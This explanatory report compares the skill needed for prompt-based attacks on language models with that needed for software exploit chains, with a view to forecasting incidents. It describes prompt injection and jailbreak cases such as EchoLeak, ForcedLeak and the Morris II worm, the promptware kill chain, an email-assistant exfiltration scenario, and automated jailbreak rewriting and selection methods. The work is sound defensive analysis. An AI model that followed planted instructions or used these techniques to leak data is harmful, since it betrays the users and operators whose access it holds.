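# How much skill prompt-based attacks on language models require, and what this means for forecasting AI incidents

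## What prompt-based attacks and exploit chains are, and what counts as skill

A prompt-based attack targets a language model through the text, images or files it reads, rather than through a flaw in its program code. People often say that such attacks take no particular skill because anyone who can write a sentence can try one, whereas breaking into a computer through its software takes a specialist. The claim matters for forecasting because the number of people able to attack a system affects how many incidents its owners should expect. Testing it requires clear definitions of both kinds of attack and of skill.

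### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes which tokens are likely to come next, adds one of them to the text and repeats. The text it starts from is the prompt. Companies offer models as chatbots and also build them into other products, usually by writing a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the software places before whatever the user types. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can send email, run code or buy things as well as answer.

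Developers train commercial models to refuse some requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to help its own user with such a request. *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a jailbreak as a question *q* that the model would normally refuse, combined with a text *p* that gets the model to answer it. A harmless example is a user persuading a chatbot to swear when it was trained not to.

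Prompt injection instead targets the task that a developer or another user has given the model. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text himself. The data scientist Riley Goodside demonstrated this on a translation app in September 2022, as IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* recounts. Instead of entering an English sentence to be translated into French, the user told the app to ignore the translation task and print a silly phrase, and it did. In indirect prompt injection, an outsider plants the instructions in something the model will read later while doing a task for someone else. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose software uses a model to score CVs. Without accessing the recruiter's system himself, a candidate instructs the model to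 approve him by adding a line to his CV that the recruiter doesn't see.

Writers often use these terms more loosely than the definitions above. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) notes confusion over what "prompt injection" means, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says jailbreaking can be a subclass or a goal of prompt injection. TechTarget's *Prompt injection attacks*, a guest post by the penetration tester Joshua Wright, uses the term for rewording a question about identity fraud until ChatGPT answers it, which is a jailbreak under the definitions above. Two counts of "prompt injection" may therefore cover different events.

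### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

Prompt injection exploits a weakness that earlier technologies also had. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) traces it to telephone networks that carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so a caller could operate the switches by whistling. The phone companies fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel. SQL injection relies on the same weakness in software. An attacker types database commands into a web form that expects a name or address, and the database runs them.

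Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance and pass the user's entry separately, so that the database can never run the entry as a command. Language models have no equivalent. The system prompt, the user's message and any documents reach the model as one stream of tokens, and it predicts the next token from all of them. Training can make a model more likely to follow the developer's text than text inside a document, and developers can mark which passages are data. As David C points out, these measures add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that does not have one. He doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection, and he warns against filters for known attack phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways.

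Prompt-based attacks are written in ordinary language and need no programming, which is the main technical reason to expect them to require little skill. Any given attempt may still fail. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes the main difficulty as writing the malicious text, often without knowing the system prompt or how the application processes its input.

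What the attacker gains depends on the application. Chris Bakke got a car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. Wright, writing for TechTarget, was unimpressed because the dealer was unlikely to honour the offer. Wright changed his mind about the danger after cases such as EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that the firm Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. An email to a Microsoft 365 user could contain instructions that made the assistant leak sensitive data. For an agent, the worst case is roughly what an attacker could do with direct access to its tools.

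### Exploit chains

An exploit is a method of using a software vulnerability, and an exploit chain uses several vulnerabilities in sequence, each step giving the access that the next one needs. Suppose a company's website has a form open to SQL injection. An attacker uses it to run code on the database server, but only with the limited rights of the database program. He then uses a second flaw, in the server's operating system, to gain administrator rights and read stored passwords. A third flaw lets him into the machine that holds the backups. If any step fails, the attack stops there unless he finds another route.

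Each link can require different knowledge, such as web applications for the first and operating systems for the second. The attacker also has to defeat defences in modern systems that are meant to make exploits unreliable, such as shuffling the locations of programs in memory. But chaining can also make an attack easier. Common Criteria (2022), the methodology of the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, warns that several vulnerabilities that each look hard to exploit may still weaken a system in combination, since exploiting one may make it possible to exploit another.

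A jailbreak is therefore not equivalent to an exploit chain, because it ends with a model's answer, while the chain, as described, ends with the attacker holding something of value. A prompt injection may be one step in a longer attack.

### Attacking a model and misusing one

Reports on AI and security often fail to distinguish between two uses of prompts. One is attacking a model, as in all the examples above. The other is getting a model to help attack something else, for instance by writing a fraudulent email or malware. IBM's article on prompt injection quotes the company's threat-intelligence architect, Chenta Lee, as saying that attackers no longer need programming languages to create malicious code, because they can command a model in English. That remark is about misuse and doesn't show how hard it is to hijack somebody's email assistant. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a set of security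 tests for language models, covers both uses by evaluating models as autonomous attackers on computer networks and defining the prompts people use to attack models.

Criminals sometimes jailbreak a model in order to misuse it, but jailbreaking and misuse require separate skills. Getting past a model's refusal doesn't teach someone how to carry out a crime with the answer. Some misuse needs no jailbreak, because the request looks harmless. For example, a model has no reason to refuse when a fraudster asks it to write a polite business email.

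### The parts of skill

"Skill" in everyday speech covers several things that evaluators measure separately. Under Common Criteria, evaluators rate an attack by its attack potential, which is the effort an attacker needs to succeed. They score five factors and add up the points.

| Factor | What it covers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) |
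| Expertise | General knowledge of the product type and of attack methods | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Information about this particular product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | How much access the attack needs, and the risk of detection | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Hardware and software | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

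A total of 0 to 9 means that an attacker with "Basic" potential can succeed. The next bands are Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13), Moderate (14 to 19), High (20 to 24) and Beyond High (25 and over). According to the methodology, nobody has proved these values mathematically, and evaluators may need to adjust them for a given technology.

Some invented cases illustrate the scale. The candidate with the doctored CV needs an afternoon, no training, public information and a word processor, and scores 0. An expert (6) who spends two months (7) on an exploit chain, with easy access (1) and specialised tools (4), scores 18, or Moderate. An expert (6) who spends a month (4) on a universal jailbreak, one that succeeds across a whole range of forbidden requests, using only a public chatbot, scores 10. That is above the Basic band, even though the attack consists only of prose.

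Time weighs heavily in this scheme. A layman who needs seven months scores 19, while an expert who finishes in two weeks scores 8. Common Criteria notes that the factors can also substitute for one another, since expertise or equipment may save time. A claim that an attack "needs no expertise" is therefore incomplete without the time required. The score excludes motivation because it is hard to derive a probability of attack from motivation, except at the extremes. Attack potential measures how hard an attack is, so a forecaster needs other evidence to estimate how many people will try.

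The expertise factor fits prompt-based attacks least well. Common Criteria defines an expert by familiarity with algorithms, protocols, hardware and known attack methods. *Securing Educational LLMs* (2025) rates direct prompt injection as low in complexity and a well-known role-play jailbreak as medium, and says that some jailbreaks depend more on creativity and insight into how models interpret instructions than on technical expertise. Yu and colleagues also call writing jailbreak prompts "non-trivial". Someone who writes them well but has never studied computing would count as a layman under the standard, so even if laymen can carry out these attacks, their ability to do so may vary widely.

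The other common yardstick is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores the severity of software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. One component is Attack Complexity. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) rates it Low if the attacker can expect repeatable success without working around any defence specific to the target, and High if the attacker must evade built-in protections or first obtain a secret. Scorers must assume that the attacker already knows the vulnerability perfectly, and they disregard the time and number of attempts, so a Low rating doesn't mean that a beginner could manage the attack. An exploit that took an expert a year to discover can rate Low if it then works every time. The definition has also changed between versions. CERT/CC's *Attack Complexity* shows that an earlier one was based on conditions beyond the attacker's control.

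Prompt-based attacks are hard to place in this rating. A prompt that works on three tries in ten does not give repeatable success, yet its author may have done nothing that a security engineer would recognise as evading a protection. CVSS has a separate component, Attack Requirements, for attacks that may need several attempts, but its entries describe conditions such as a race between two processes. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) scored 56 attacks on language models with CVSS and three other systems and found that the scores barely varied between attacks. Three language models assigned the scores and the two researchers checked the reasoning, so the scorers may account for some of the similarity. Still, nearly identical scores for very different attacks are of little use for ranking the skill those attacks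 require.

### Finding an attack and reusing one

Discovering an attack takes different work from copying it. The European Union's rules for smartcards separate the two, unlike the general Common Criteria methodology, because card issuers need to know how much effort an attack takes once the instructions are on the internet. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from the EU's cybersecurity agency, splits every attack into identification and exploitation. In identification, an attacker creates the attack, proves that it works, and produces a script with step-by-step instructions. In exploitation, a different attacker follows the script on another card. The evaluator rates the phases separately and then adds the points. Time counts for more in the second phase (4 points for up to a week, against 2 in the first), so an attack that stays slow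 to repeat rates as harder. If the first attacker extracts a master key common to all the cards, exploitation earns no points.

The scheme assumes that the discoverer shares everything, but ENISA concedes that rival criminal groups may not. Jailbreak writers often share their prompts. Yu and colleagues gathered 448 of them from forums, code repositories and chat groups, where hobbyists post prompts and vote on which ones work. While a prompt still works, reusing it takes little more than copying and pasting.

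Much of the apparent skill gap between the two kinds of attack comes from comparing a reused prompt with a newly discovered exploit chain. Software exploits are reused too, and Common Criteria mentions free attack tools that need little expertise to run. A fair comparison would match discovery with discovery, or reuse with reuse. The two kinds of attack may still differ when a copied attack stops working. Developers update their models against known jailbreaks, and a company that hosts its own model can do so for all users at once. A layman can at least try to reword a failed prompt, whereas repairing a failed exploit usually requires understanding the code. The smartcard rules distinguish experts from proficient attackers partly by their ability to adapt an attack beyond adjusting its settings.

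### Success rates and the number of tries

Most experiments on prompt-based attacks report an attack success rate, the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. This rate depends on what the researchers count as a success and what they count as an attempt. A model may stop refusing but still give a vague or useless answer, so Yu and colleagues measured both how often a prompt got past the restrictions and how detailed the harmful answer was. An attempt may be one message, one conversation, or one forbidden request from a list, tried several times.

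A low success rate per try protects a defender only if attackers give up early, because the chance of at least one success grows with the number of tries. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At a success rate of 1% per try, that chance is about 10% after ten tries, 63% after a hundred and over 99% after five hundred.

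A worked example in Common Criteria makes the same point with a terminal that asks for a pass number. In the worst case, users' choices leave 5,026 possible numbers, and the terminal permits 60 guesses an hour. An attacker without any expertise will find the number in about 42 hours on average, and the methodology gives the whole attack a single point.

Real attempts on a model are seldom independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. An average success rate of 1% may mean that one request in a hundred always works and the other ninety-nine never do, in which case repeating a refused request gains nothing. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts. Repeated attempts also take time and risk detection. A provider may close the account, and David C advises companies to log failed tool calls because an attacker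 will probably have to refine an injection before it works. In indirect injection, a single planted web page may give the attacker a new attempt each time someone's agent reads it.

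## Threat analysis: where each kind of attack needs a specialist

Suppose an attacker wants confidential documents from an employee's mailbox. The company runs its own mail server and gives its staff an AI assistant that reads their email. The attacker could break into the server with an exploit chain or send the employee an email containing instructions for the assistant. Both routes require getting in, reaching the documents and getting copies out, so they can be compared step by step.

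### Two routes into a mailbox

The table gives rough estimates of what each step requires from an attacker who works out the attack himself instead of copying one. Each cell lists expertise (using the Common Criteria terms layman, proficient and expert), then time, then knowledge of the target. The estimates are illustrative and are not based on measurements.

| Step | Exploit chain | Instructions in an email |
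|---|---|---|
| Get in | Expert; weeks or months; the make and version of the mail server | Layman; minutes; an employee's address, and the fact that an assistant reads the mail |
| Make the attack work on this target | Expert; days or weeks; the exact software build and settings | Layman to expert; minutes to weeks; which assistant it is and what it refuses |
| Reach the mailbox | Proficient or expert; hours or days; how the server assigns rights | No further work, because the assistant already has the employee's access |
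| Find the documents | Proficient; hours; how the server stores mail | Layman; minutes; roughly what the documents are about |
| Get copies out | Proficient; hours or days; what the company monitors | Proficient or expert; days or weeks; which outside addresses the assistant can contact |

Most of the work in the exploit chain comes at the start. The attacker has to find a flaw in the server's software, and he may search for months without success. He then has to turn a flaw that only crashes a program into one that runs his commands. In *Picking apart PHP2Shell*, the security researcher AndrewMohawk (2026) describes how much work this second step can take for a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. AndrewMohawk could trigger each flaw, but running a command also required memory addresses that depended on the PHP build, the type of processor and the server's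 set-up. Once an attacker controls a server, finding and copying the mail is closer to a system administrator's ordinary work, although he still has to avoid setting off alarms.

Getting in with the planted email takes almost no effort. The difficulty of the second step depends on what the attacker wants the assistant to do. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) points out that an injection may be enough on its own if it requests something the model would normally do. Searching a mailbox is an ordinary task for an email assistant. If the model refuses or a filter catches the message, the attacker also needs a jailbreak or a disguise, which can turn minutes of work into weeks. He can practise on his own subscription to the same product, just as an exploit writer can practise on his own copy of the server.

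Getting the documents out is often the hardest part of the email route. The assistant normally answers the employee, so the attacker has to make it send data to a place he controls, preferably without the employee noticing. The application may allow only approved destinations. In the 2025 ForcedLeak demonstration, which Brodt and colleagues include among their cases, researchers got customer records out of Salesforce's Agentforce by buying an approved web domain whose registration had expired. Anyone could have bought it for five dollars, but someone first had to study the product closely enough to know that the domain was on the approved list and for sale.

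Control of the server can give an attacker every mailbox on it, while the planted email reaches only what one employee's assistant can read. An attacker who wants just one mailbox may use neither route and instead try to trick the employee into revealing a password. Exploit chains take a lot of skill, so a prompt-based attack can be much easier than one and still be harder than ordinary fraud.

### The promptware kill chain

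Security teams often describe an intrusion as a "kill chain", a sequence of stages at which a defender has a chance to stop it. The defence company Lockheed Martin published the best-known version in 2011. Brodt and colleagues adapt the idea to what they call promptware, meaning text, images or audio that make a language model behave like malware by misusing the permissions of the application around it. Their chain has seven stages:

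1. **Initial access.** The attacker's instructions enter the text that the model is working from. This is the prompt injection itself.
2. **Privilege escalation.** A jailbreak gets the model to do something that its training or its system prompt forbids.
3. **Reconnaissance.** The instructions have the model find out which files, tools and connections the application offers.
4. **Persistence.** The instructions survive beyond one exchange, either in a stored email or document that the application will retrieve again, or in the assistant's long-term memory.
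5. **Command and control.** The application keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker, who can now change his aims.
6. **Lateral movement.** The attack spreads to other agents, applications or users.
7. **Actions on objective.** The attacker gets what he came for, such as stolen data, a payment or the ability to run code.

An attack can skip stages. The mailbox theft needs only the first and last stages, plus a jailbreak if the model refuses. Command and control depends on persistence and on an application that fetches text from the internet. Reconnaissance is unnecessary when the attacker has written the instructions for a particular product.

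Reconnaissance could in principle reduce the skill an attacker needs. A conventional intruder studies the target before breaking in, but in promptware the model gathers this information after the break-in, so the attacker might not have to know in advance which application he has reached. However, Brodt and colleagues recorded reconnaissance in only one of the 36 studies and incidents they examined from February 2023 to January 2026.

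The attacks came to involve more stages over those three years. None of the three cases from 2023 had more than three stages, whereas 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026 had at least four. The paper's stage counts for the whole period add up to 22 cases with four or more stages (the abstract gives "at least twenty-one"). No case had more than five. Only two achieved command and control through prompts alone. In several others, the attackers used a prompt to run code on a machine and then installed conventional malware, which required conventional tools and some knowledge of how to use them.

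The number of stages in an attack is a poor measure of the skill it requires, though. For example, the case table marks persistence in 17 attacks, but in nine of those the planted message or document just stayed where the application would read it again, as an email does in an inbox. Writing instructions into an assistant's permanent memory, as researchers did with ChatGPT in September 2024, takes more knowledge of the product, because the attacker has to find out how that memory works and get the model to change it.

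Spreading an attack usually takes more planning. The Morris II worm, a research demonstration from March 2024, targeted email assistants. It instructed an assistant to leak data and to copy the instructions into outgoing mail, so that they would reach other people's assistants. Whoever writes such instructions has to make sure they work on the first assistant and are copied intact, but has to do this only once.

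The people behind these cases were mostly specialists. The paper's references credit one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, with 12 of the 36, and many of the others come from security firms and academic groups. Brodt and colleagues selected prominent cases, and researchers tend to publish attacks that are new or impressive, so simple attacks by amateurs may be missing. The collection is good evidence that the longer attacks are possible, but not that an untrained person could put one together. The claim that prompt-based attacks need little skill is therefore strongest for initial access, weaker for getting data out of a well-defended application, and weakest for implanting instructions in memory or making them spread.

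### What exploit chains cost

Prices also indicate how hard exploit chains are to build. Many published prices are for zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed.

The most detailed study of the work involved came from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in 2017. It covered more than 200 zero-day flaws from 2002 to 2016, about 40% of them still unknown to the public. Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017) reports that the flaws stayed undetected for 6.9 years on average, and that the median time to develop a fully working exploit once someone had found a flaw was 22 days. The 22 days exclude the time spent finding the flaw, and the people developing the exploits already knew how to write them.

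Market prices depend on more than labour. *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights* (blkstone, 2017), a repost of extracts from the RAND report, says that the buyer can often decide what to pay regardless of how long the work took. One firm told the RAND researchers that it charged three to five times the public list prices of Zerodium, a company that bought exploits.

It also matters whether anyone paid the published price. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) ranks leaked invoices and government disclosures as the most reliable evidence, and treats brokers' price lists and forum advertisements only as offers. The table makes the same distinction for figures from *Confirmed Historical Prices* and three other sources: the news sites Red Hot Cyber and ForkLog, and Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026), which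 reproduces advertisements from criminal forums.

| Date | Item | Amount | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Access to the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone, sold by the firm Azimuth | $900,000 | Sale, reported by journalists in 2021 | *Confirmed Historical Prices* |
| 2022 | Chain of five Android flaws | $605,000 | Bounty paid by Google, then its record | ForkLog |
| 2024 | iPhone exploit | Up to $7 million | Offer by the broker Crowdfense | Red Hot Cyber |
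| 2024 | Android exploit | Up to $5 million | Offer by Crowdfense | Red Hot Cyber |
| 2025 | Top offer from the Russian broker Operation Zero | Up to $20 million | Offer | Red Hot Cyber |
| May 2026 | Exploit for Microsoft Exchange, a mail server | $200,000 | Seller's asking price | Positive Technologies |
| May 2026 | Exploit for WordPress, software for building websites | $105,000 | Seller's asking price | Positive Technologies |

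The multimillion-dollar offers are for phone exploits, so they are a poor guide to the cost of breaking into a company. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter*, which compiled public price lists as of early 2026, found that brokers pay much less for flaws in edge devices, the equipment at the boundary between a company's network and the internet. The Exchange advertisement is the nearest match to the mailbox example. Even for $200,000, the buyer may get less than advertised, because the seller refers to flaws that Microsoft patched in 2021. Still, judging by these prices, an attacker without expertise would probably need a substantial budget to buy a working zero-day. The email route doesn't require that purchase, although getting the documents out can take expertise and weeks of work.

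The RAND study's data end in 2016, before language models could help anyone find a flaw or write an exploit. Red Hot Cyber attributes a rise in prices since then partly to higher demand and partly to better security in modern devices. Legitimate buyers also spend heavily, and ForkLog puts Google's bounty payments for 2025 at about $17 million. Attackers still use many zero-days despite the prices. Critical Start's *Understanding and Defending Against Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* cites a Google count of 90 exploited in 2025, up 15% from the previous year.

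### Software flaws found with AI

Language models are making software exploits easier to develop, which may be narrowing the gap in skill between the two kinds of attack. The best-known example is a pair of critical PHP flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that let someone without an account run code on a server. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the security firm Calif found the first flaw in August 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI funded. Google's Wiz team independently found the flaws some weeks later, using both Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol.

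People had come close to this discovery before. According to Calif's *php2shell*, someone reported a related memory fault to the PHP project in 2020 and auditors found it again in 2024, but it remained unfixed because nobody proved that an attacker could exploit it. In 2026, Calif's team had the beginnings of an attack on WordPress sites within a few days of starting the audit, and later found two more variants that gave reliable exploits. Reaching working exploits took two weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. That is somewhat faster than RAND's median of 22 days, though a single case can't be fairly compared with a median across many. It is more striking that nobody had publicly turned the fault into an attack in the six years it had been on record.

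The finders disagree about how much the models helped. Wiz's researchers said that the models made it substantially easier to build a working exploit (Cross, 2026, *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities*). Calif used only generally available models and no special tools, but said that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. Its account supports this. The team had expected to find nothing critical, because others had already audited PHP extensively with AI, but it succeeded after asking questions based on a similar flaw that the researcher Stefan Esser had found in 2004.

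The PHP case is therefore strong evidence that AI saves experts time, but much weaker evidence that it replaces their expertise. If the earlier audits used comparable models and missed the flaw, a layman with the same subscription would probably have missed it too. But Common Criteria notes that expertise and time can substitute for each other, and a model that needs less guidance would reduce the need for both. In its review of zero-days exploited in 2025, Google Cloud expected attackers to use AI during 2026 to find flaws and develop exploits faster. That would shorten the two steps of the exploit chain that take the most effort in the mailbox comparison. Estimates of the skill gap made before 2026 may therefore already be too large.

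### Patching a flaw and containing a weakness

Programmers can usually fix a software flaw because it is a specific mistake in the code. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes one of the two PHP flaws. When a request reached its memory limit partway through certain operations, PHP sometimes kept half-finished data and later treated it as complete. The maintainers could fix the code, and an exploit that relied on this mistake would then fail on every server that installed the new version.

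The repair was slow and untidy. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of private coordination among maintainers, researchers and security companies before the patches came out on 21 October 2026. Amazon still recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the release, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), and on release day many operators had to work out whether they ran PHP at all. In November the project patched seven more critical vulnerabilities, one of which existed because an earlier PHP2Shell fix was incomplete, as Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

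Prompt injection gives programmers no equivalent mistake to correct, because the model reads instructions and data as one stream of tokens. The ability to follow instructions makes the model useful, but it also lets the model follow an attacker's instructions in an email. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security and a contributor to the security organisation OWASP, said at a conference in June 2026 that the problem was still unsolved (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Each jailbreak becomes less effective as vendors update their models, but Brodt and colleagues observe that the underlying vulnerability remains.

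Developers can still repair the software around the model. In the ForcedLeak case, removing the expired domain from the approved list would stop the agent from sending data there, however persuasive the planted instructions were. For this reason, Fogel recommends limiting what a hijacked agent can do instead of relying on prevention alone. A common rule of thumb, from the programmer Simon Willison, is to avoid combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Meta's version allows an agent only two of the three unless a human approves its actions.

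An email assistant naturally meets all three of Willison's conditions. Removing one makes it safer but less useful. Brodt and colleagues found the same trade-off more generally. Every mechanism in their review that prevented a stage of an attack, rather than just making it less likely, significantly reduced usability. These limits can also fail. Fogel said that some attacks work with only two of the conditions, and that lists of pre-approved commands have sometimes helped attackers because the commands they needed were already on the list.

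These differences affect how long an attack stays useful. A secret software exploit can work for years (6.9 on average in RAND's study), so attackers may use the product of one round of expert labour many times. After publication, the exploit works on fewer and fewer systems as owners install the patch. AI may also shorten the secret period. Ablon (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, her slides on the RAND study, defines the "collision rate" as the share of flaws that other people independently discover and disclose in a given time. Calif and Wiz found the same PHP flaws within weeks of each other, and criminals with access to similar models could presumably do the same.

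A particular injection or jailbreak may stop working much sooner than a software exploit, because providers can block it centrally. An attacker who copied the prompt from a forum may then have to wait for another one, while an attacker who understands why it worked can try a variation the same day. Forecasters have good reason to expect fewer successful attacks on a software flaw as servers install the patch. When a vendor announces that it has blocked a prompt-based attack, they can likewise expect fewer successful attacks using that wording, but the announcement doesn't justify expecting less prompt injection overall.

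## Experiments with novices: what people without training can do

Few researchers have asked untrained people to attack a language model and counted how many succeeded. One of the most direct tests is a 2024 user study by Yu and colleagues, which used a model that is now several generations old. Most later experiments have given people a different kind of task or used a program as the attacker.

### Writing a jailbreak without training

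Yu and colleagues recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth, all of whom had used ChatGPT before. They rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The researchers classed the 46 who answered 1 to 5 as novices and the other 46 as experts. Half of each class worked alone and half could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, which made four groups of 23. Everyone's task was to get GPT-3.5 to help create a believable fake news story. The researchers explained what a jailbreak is but showed no examples. Participants could try as often as they liked and stop whenever they wanted.

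Of the 46 novices, 39 started by simply typing the request, as did 11 of the experts, and the model refused every time. Many novices then made small changes to the wording, which also failed. After that they invented pretexts and fictional settings, and many got answers. Their prompts were more varied than those of the experts, most of whom imitated jailbreaks they already knew. Some novices came up with a new type of pretext, and everyone who tried it got at least one detailed answer.

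The experts, who knew more about jailbreaking, still succeeded more often and got more detailed answers. The researchers scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed reply. Experts were more likely to reach a best score of 2 or 3, and they generally had higher totals across all their attempts. Some novices never got past a refusal. The paper's abstract says that users often succeeded "regardless of their expertise in LLMs", which is true only in the sense that a novice could succeed.

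The true gap could be larger than the one measured. Self-ratings are a rough measure of skill, and few participants rated themselves 8 or above, so the "experts" were mostly people with moderate knowledge. On the other hand, everyone received the same $15 gift card regardless of the result, and some novices who failed might have succeeded with a reason to continue.

Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference to participants' best scores (p = 0.1159). Yu and colleagues take this to mean that people can succeed without AI help, and the results of the unaided groups support that. The help may still have had a modest benefit, which a comparison of 46 people with 46 others can easily miss. The reported p-value also doesn't quite match the reported t statistic of −1.4373, which would normally give a two-sided p-value of about 0.15 for groups of this size. The difference wouldn't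 be significant with either p-value.

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave participants some preparation in a more recent experiment, reported in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. The participants were 20 South Koreans from universities outside Seoul, whose graduates are stereotyped as less able. They did red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses so that the developer can fix them. After a 20-minute introduction, they had 45 minutes to get a chatbot of their choice to express prejudice against their own group, and they could consult a set of prompt templates.

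The participants made 82 attempts. They judged 52 of these successful (63%), 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful, and one person failed every time. Most early attempts stalled, but participants improved quickly after their first success, often by keeping a prompt that had worked and changing the characters in it. Attempts averaged 6.7 exchanges. Participants relied heavily on their experience of the prejudice, such as remarks they had heard from employers or parents, which is a kind of expertise that the Common Criteria scale would not measure.

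The 63% success rate isn't comparable with the results of Yu and colleagues, because the standard for success was much lower. Participants judged their own attempts, and the answers they marked as harmful included some that described real inequalities without criticising them. They noted an outright refusal in only seven of 81 responses, so many of the successes may not have been jailbreaks. Kim and colleagues also chose people for their experience of the stereotype, not for a lack of AI skills. One participant looked up jailbreaking techniques in academic papers.

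### Succeeding without a jailbreak

One recent trial with novices studied misuse of models more than attacks on them. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments difficult problems relevant to biosecurity. Some could use leading models of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others had only internet search. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

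Zhang and colleagues say in their abstract that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The body of the paper supports a weaker claim, that 89.6% of those with access to models gave no indication of difficulty. The figure comes mainly from an automated analysis of what participants wrote, so it would include people who never met a refusal and people who met one but didn't mention it. The participants were novices in biology, but not necessarily in prompting. Some had experience in evaluating models or in prompt engineering, and the paper describes its participants as ranging up to expert red-teamers.

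The trial is therefore good evidence that novices may not need to defeat safeguards, though it is poor evidence that they can. If a model answers a dangerous question asked in technical terms, the number of people able to misuse it doesn't depend on how many can write a jailbreak. Skill still affected what people got out of the models. On most tests, the best model working alone scored higher than the novices using models.

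Persistence can also replace skill. A chatbot usually picks each next token partly at random, so it may refuse a request one time and answer it the next. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, collected 100 responses to each harmful request in a set, without changing the wording. When they scored the responses by searching for preset keywords, every request seemed to have succeeded at least once. A language model with stricter scoring instructions found a success for only half of the requests, which is still a high rate for an attack that requires no rewording.

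The choice of judge mattered even more for another attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested on three open-weight models. Its success rate was 96.0% according to the keyword search and 2.7% according to the stricter judge. A high success rate in any of these experiments therefore means little unless the reader knows who or what judged the results.

### Automation as a substitute for expertise

A novice who can't write a jailbreak may be able to have a program do it. Yu and colleagues tried this on 766 failed attempts from their user study. One language model rewrote the failed prompt, GPT-3.5 answered it, and another model rated how harmful the answer was. The program repeated this up to 100 times for each prompt. In the end, 729 of the 766 prompts (95%) succeeded.

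This result contrasts sharply with the lack of a significant benefit when participants used ChatGPT as they pleased. The program could keep trying and received constant feedback. The researchers had also analysed hundreds of jailbreaks before choosing the kinds of changes it would make, so much of the expertise came from them rather than from the attacker.

Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, automated the choice of a jailbreak rather than the writing of one. Their imagined attacker, Jane, is a non-expert who can find plenty of jailbreaks online but doesn't know which will work on her target. The researchers tested 70 known jailbreaks and 11,279 harmful requests on 15 open-weight models.

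Their method treats the choice as a "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds. The gambler has to spend some money finding out which machines pay well, but wants to spend most of it on the best one. In outline, a typical version works as follows:

1. The program starts by giving each of the 70 jailbreaks the same chance of selection.
2. It takes a harmful request from a practice set, draws a jailbreak according to the current chances, and sends the combination to the target model.
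3. Another language model judges the answer, scoring it 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not.
4. The program adjusts the chances so that it selects successful jailbreaks more often, and then moves on to the next request.
5. After the practice set, it applies what it has learned to new requests.

Trying every jailbreak on all 9,036 practice requests would take 632,520 queries, whereas this method needs about one query per request. The success rate lost by learning this way is the "regret", *s*\* − *s*, where *s*\* is the success rate of the single jailbreak that turns out to be best and *s* is the program's own. With a suitable algorithm, the regret approaches zero as the practice set grows. Jane doesn't need to understand why a jailbreak works, because the program only uses whether each attempt succeeded.

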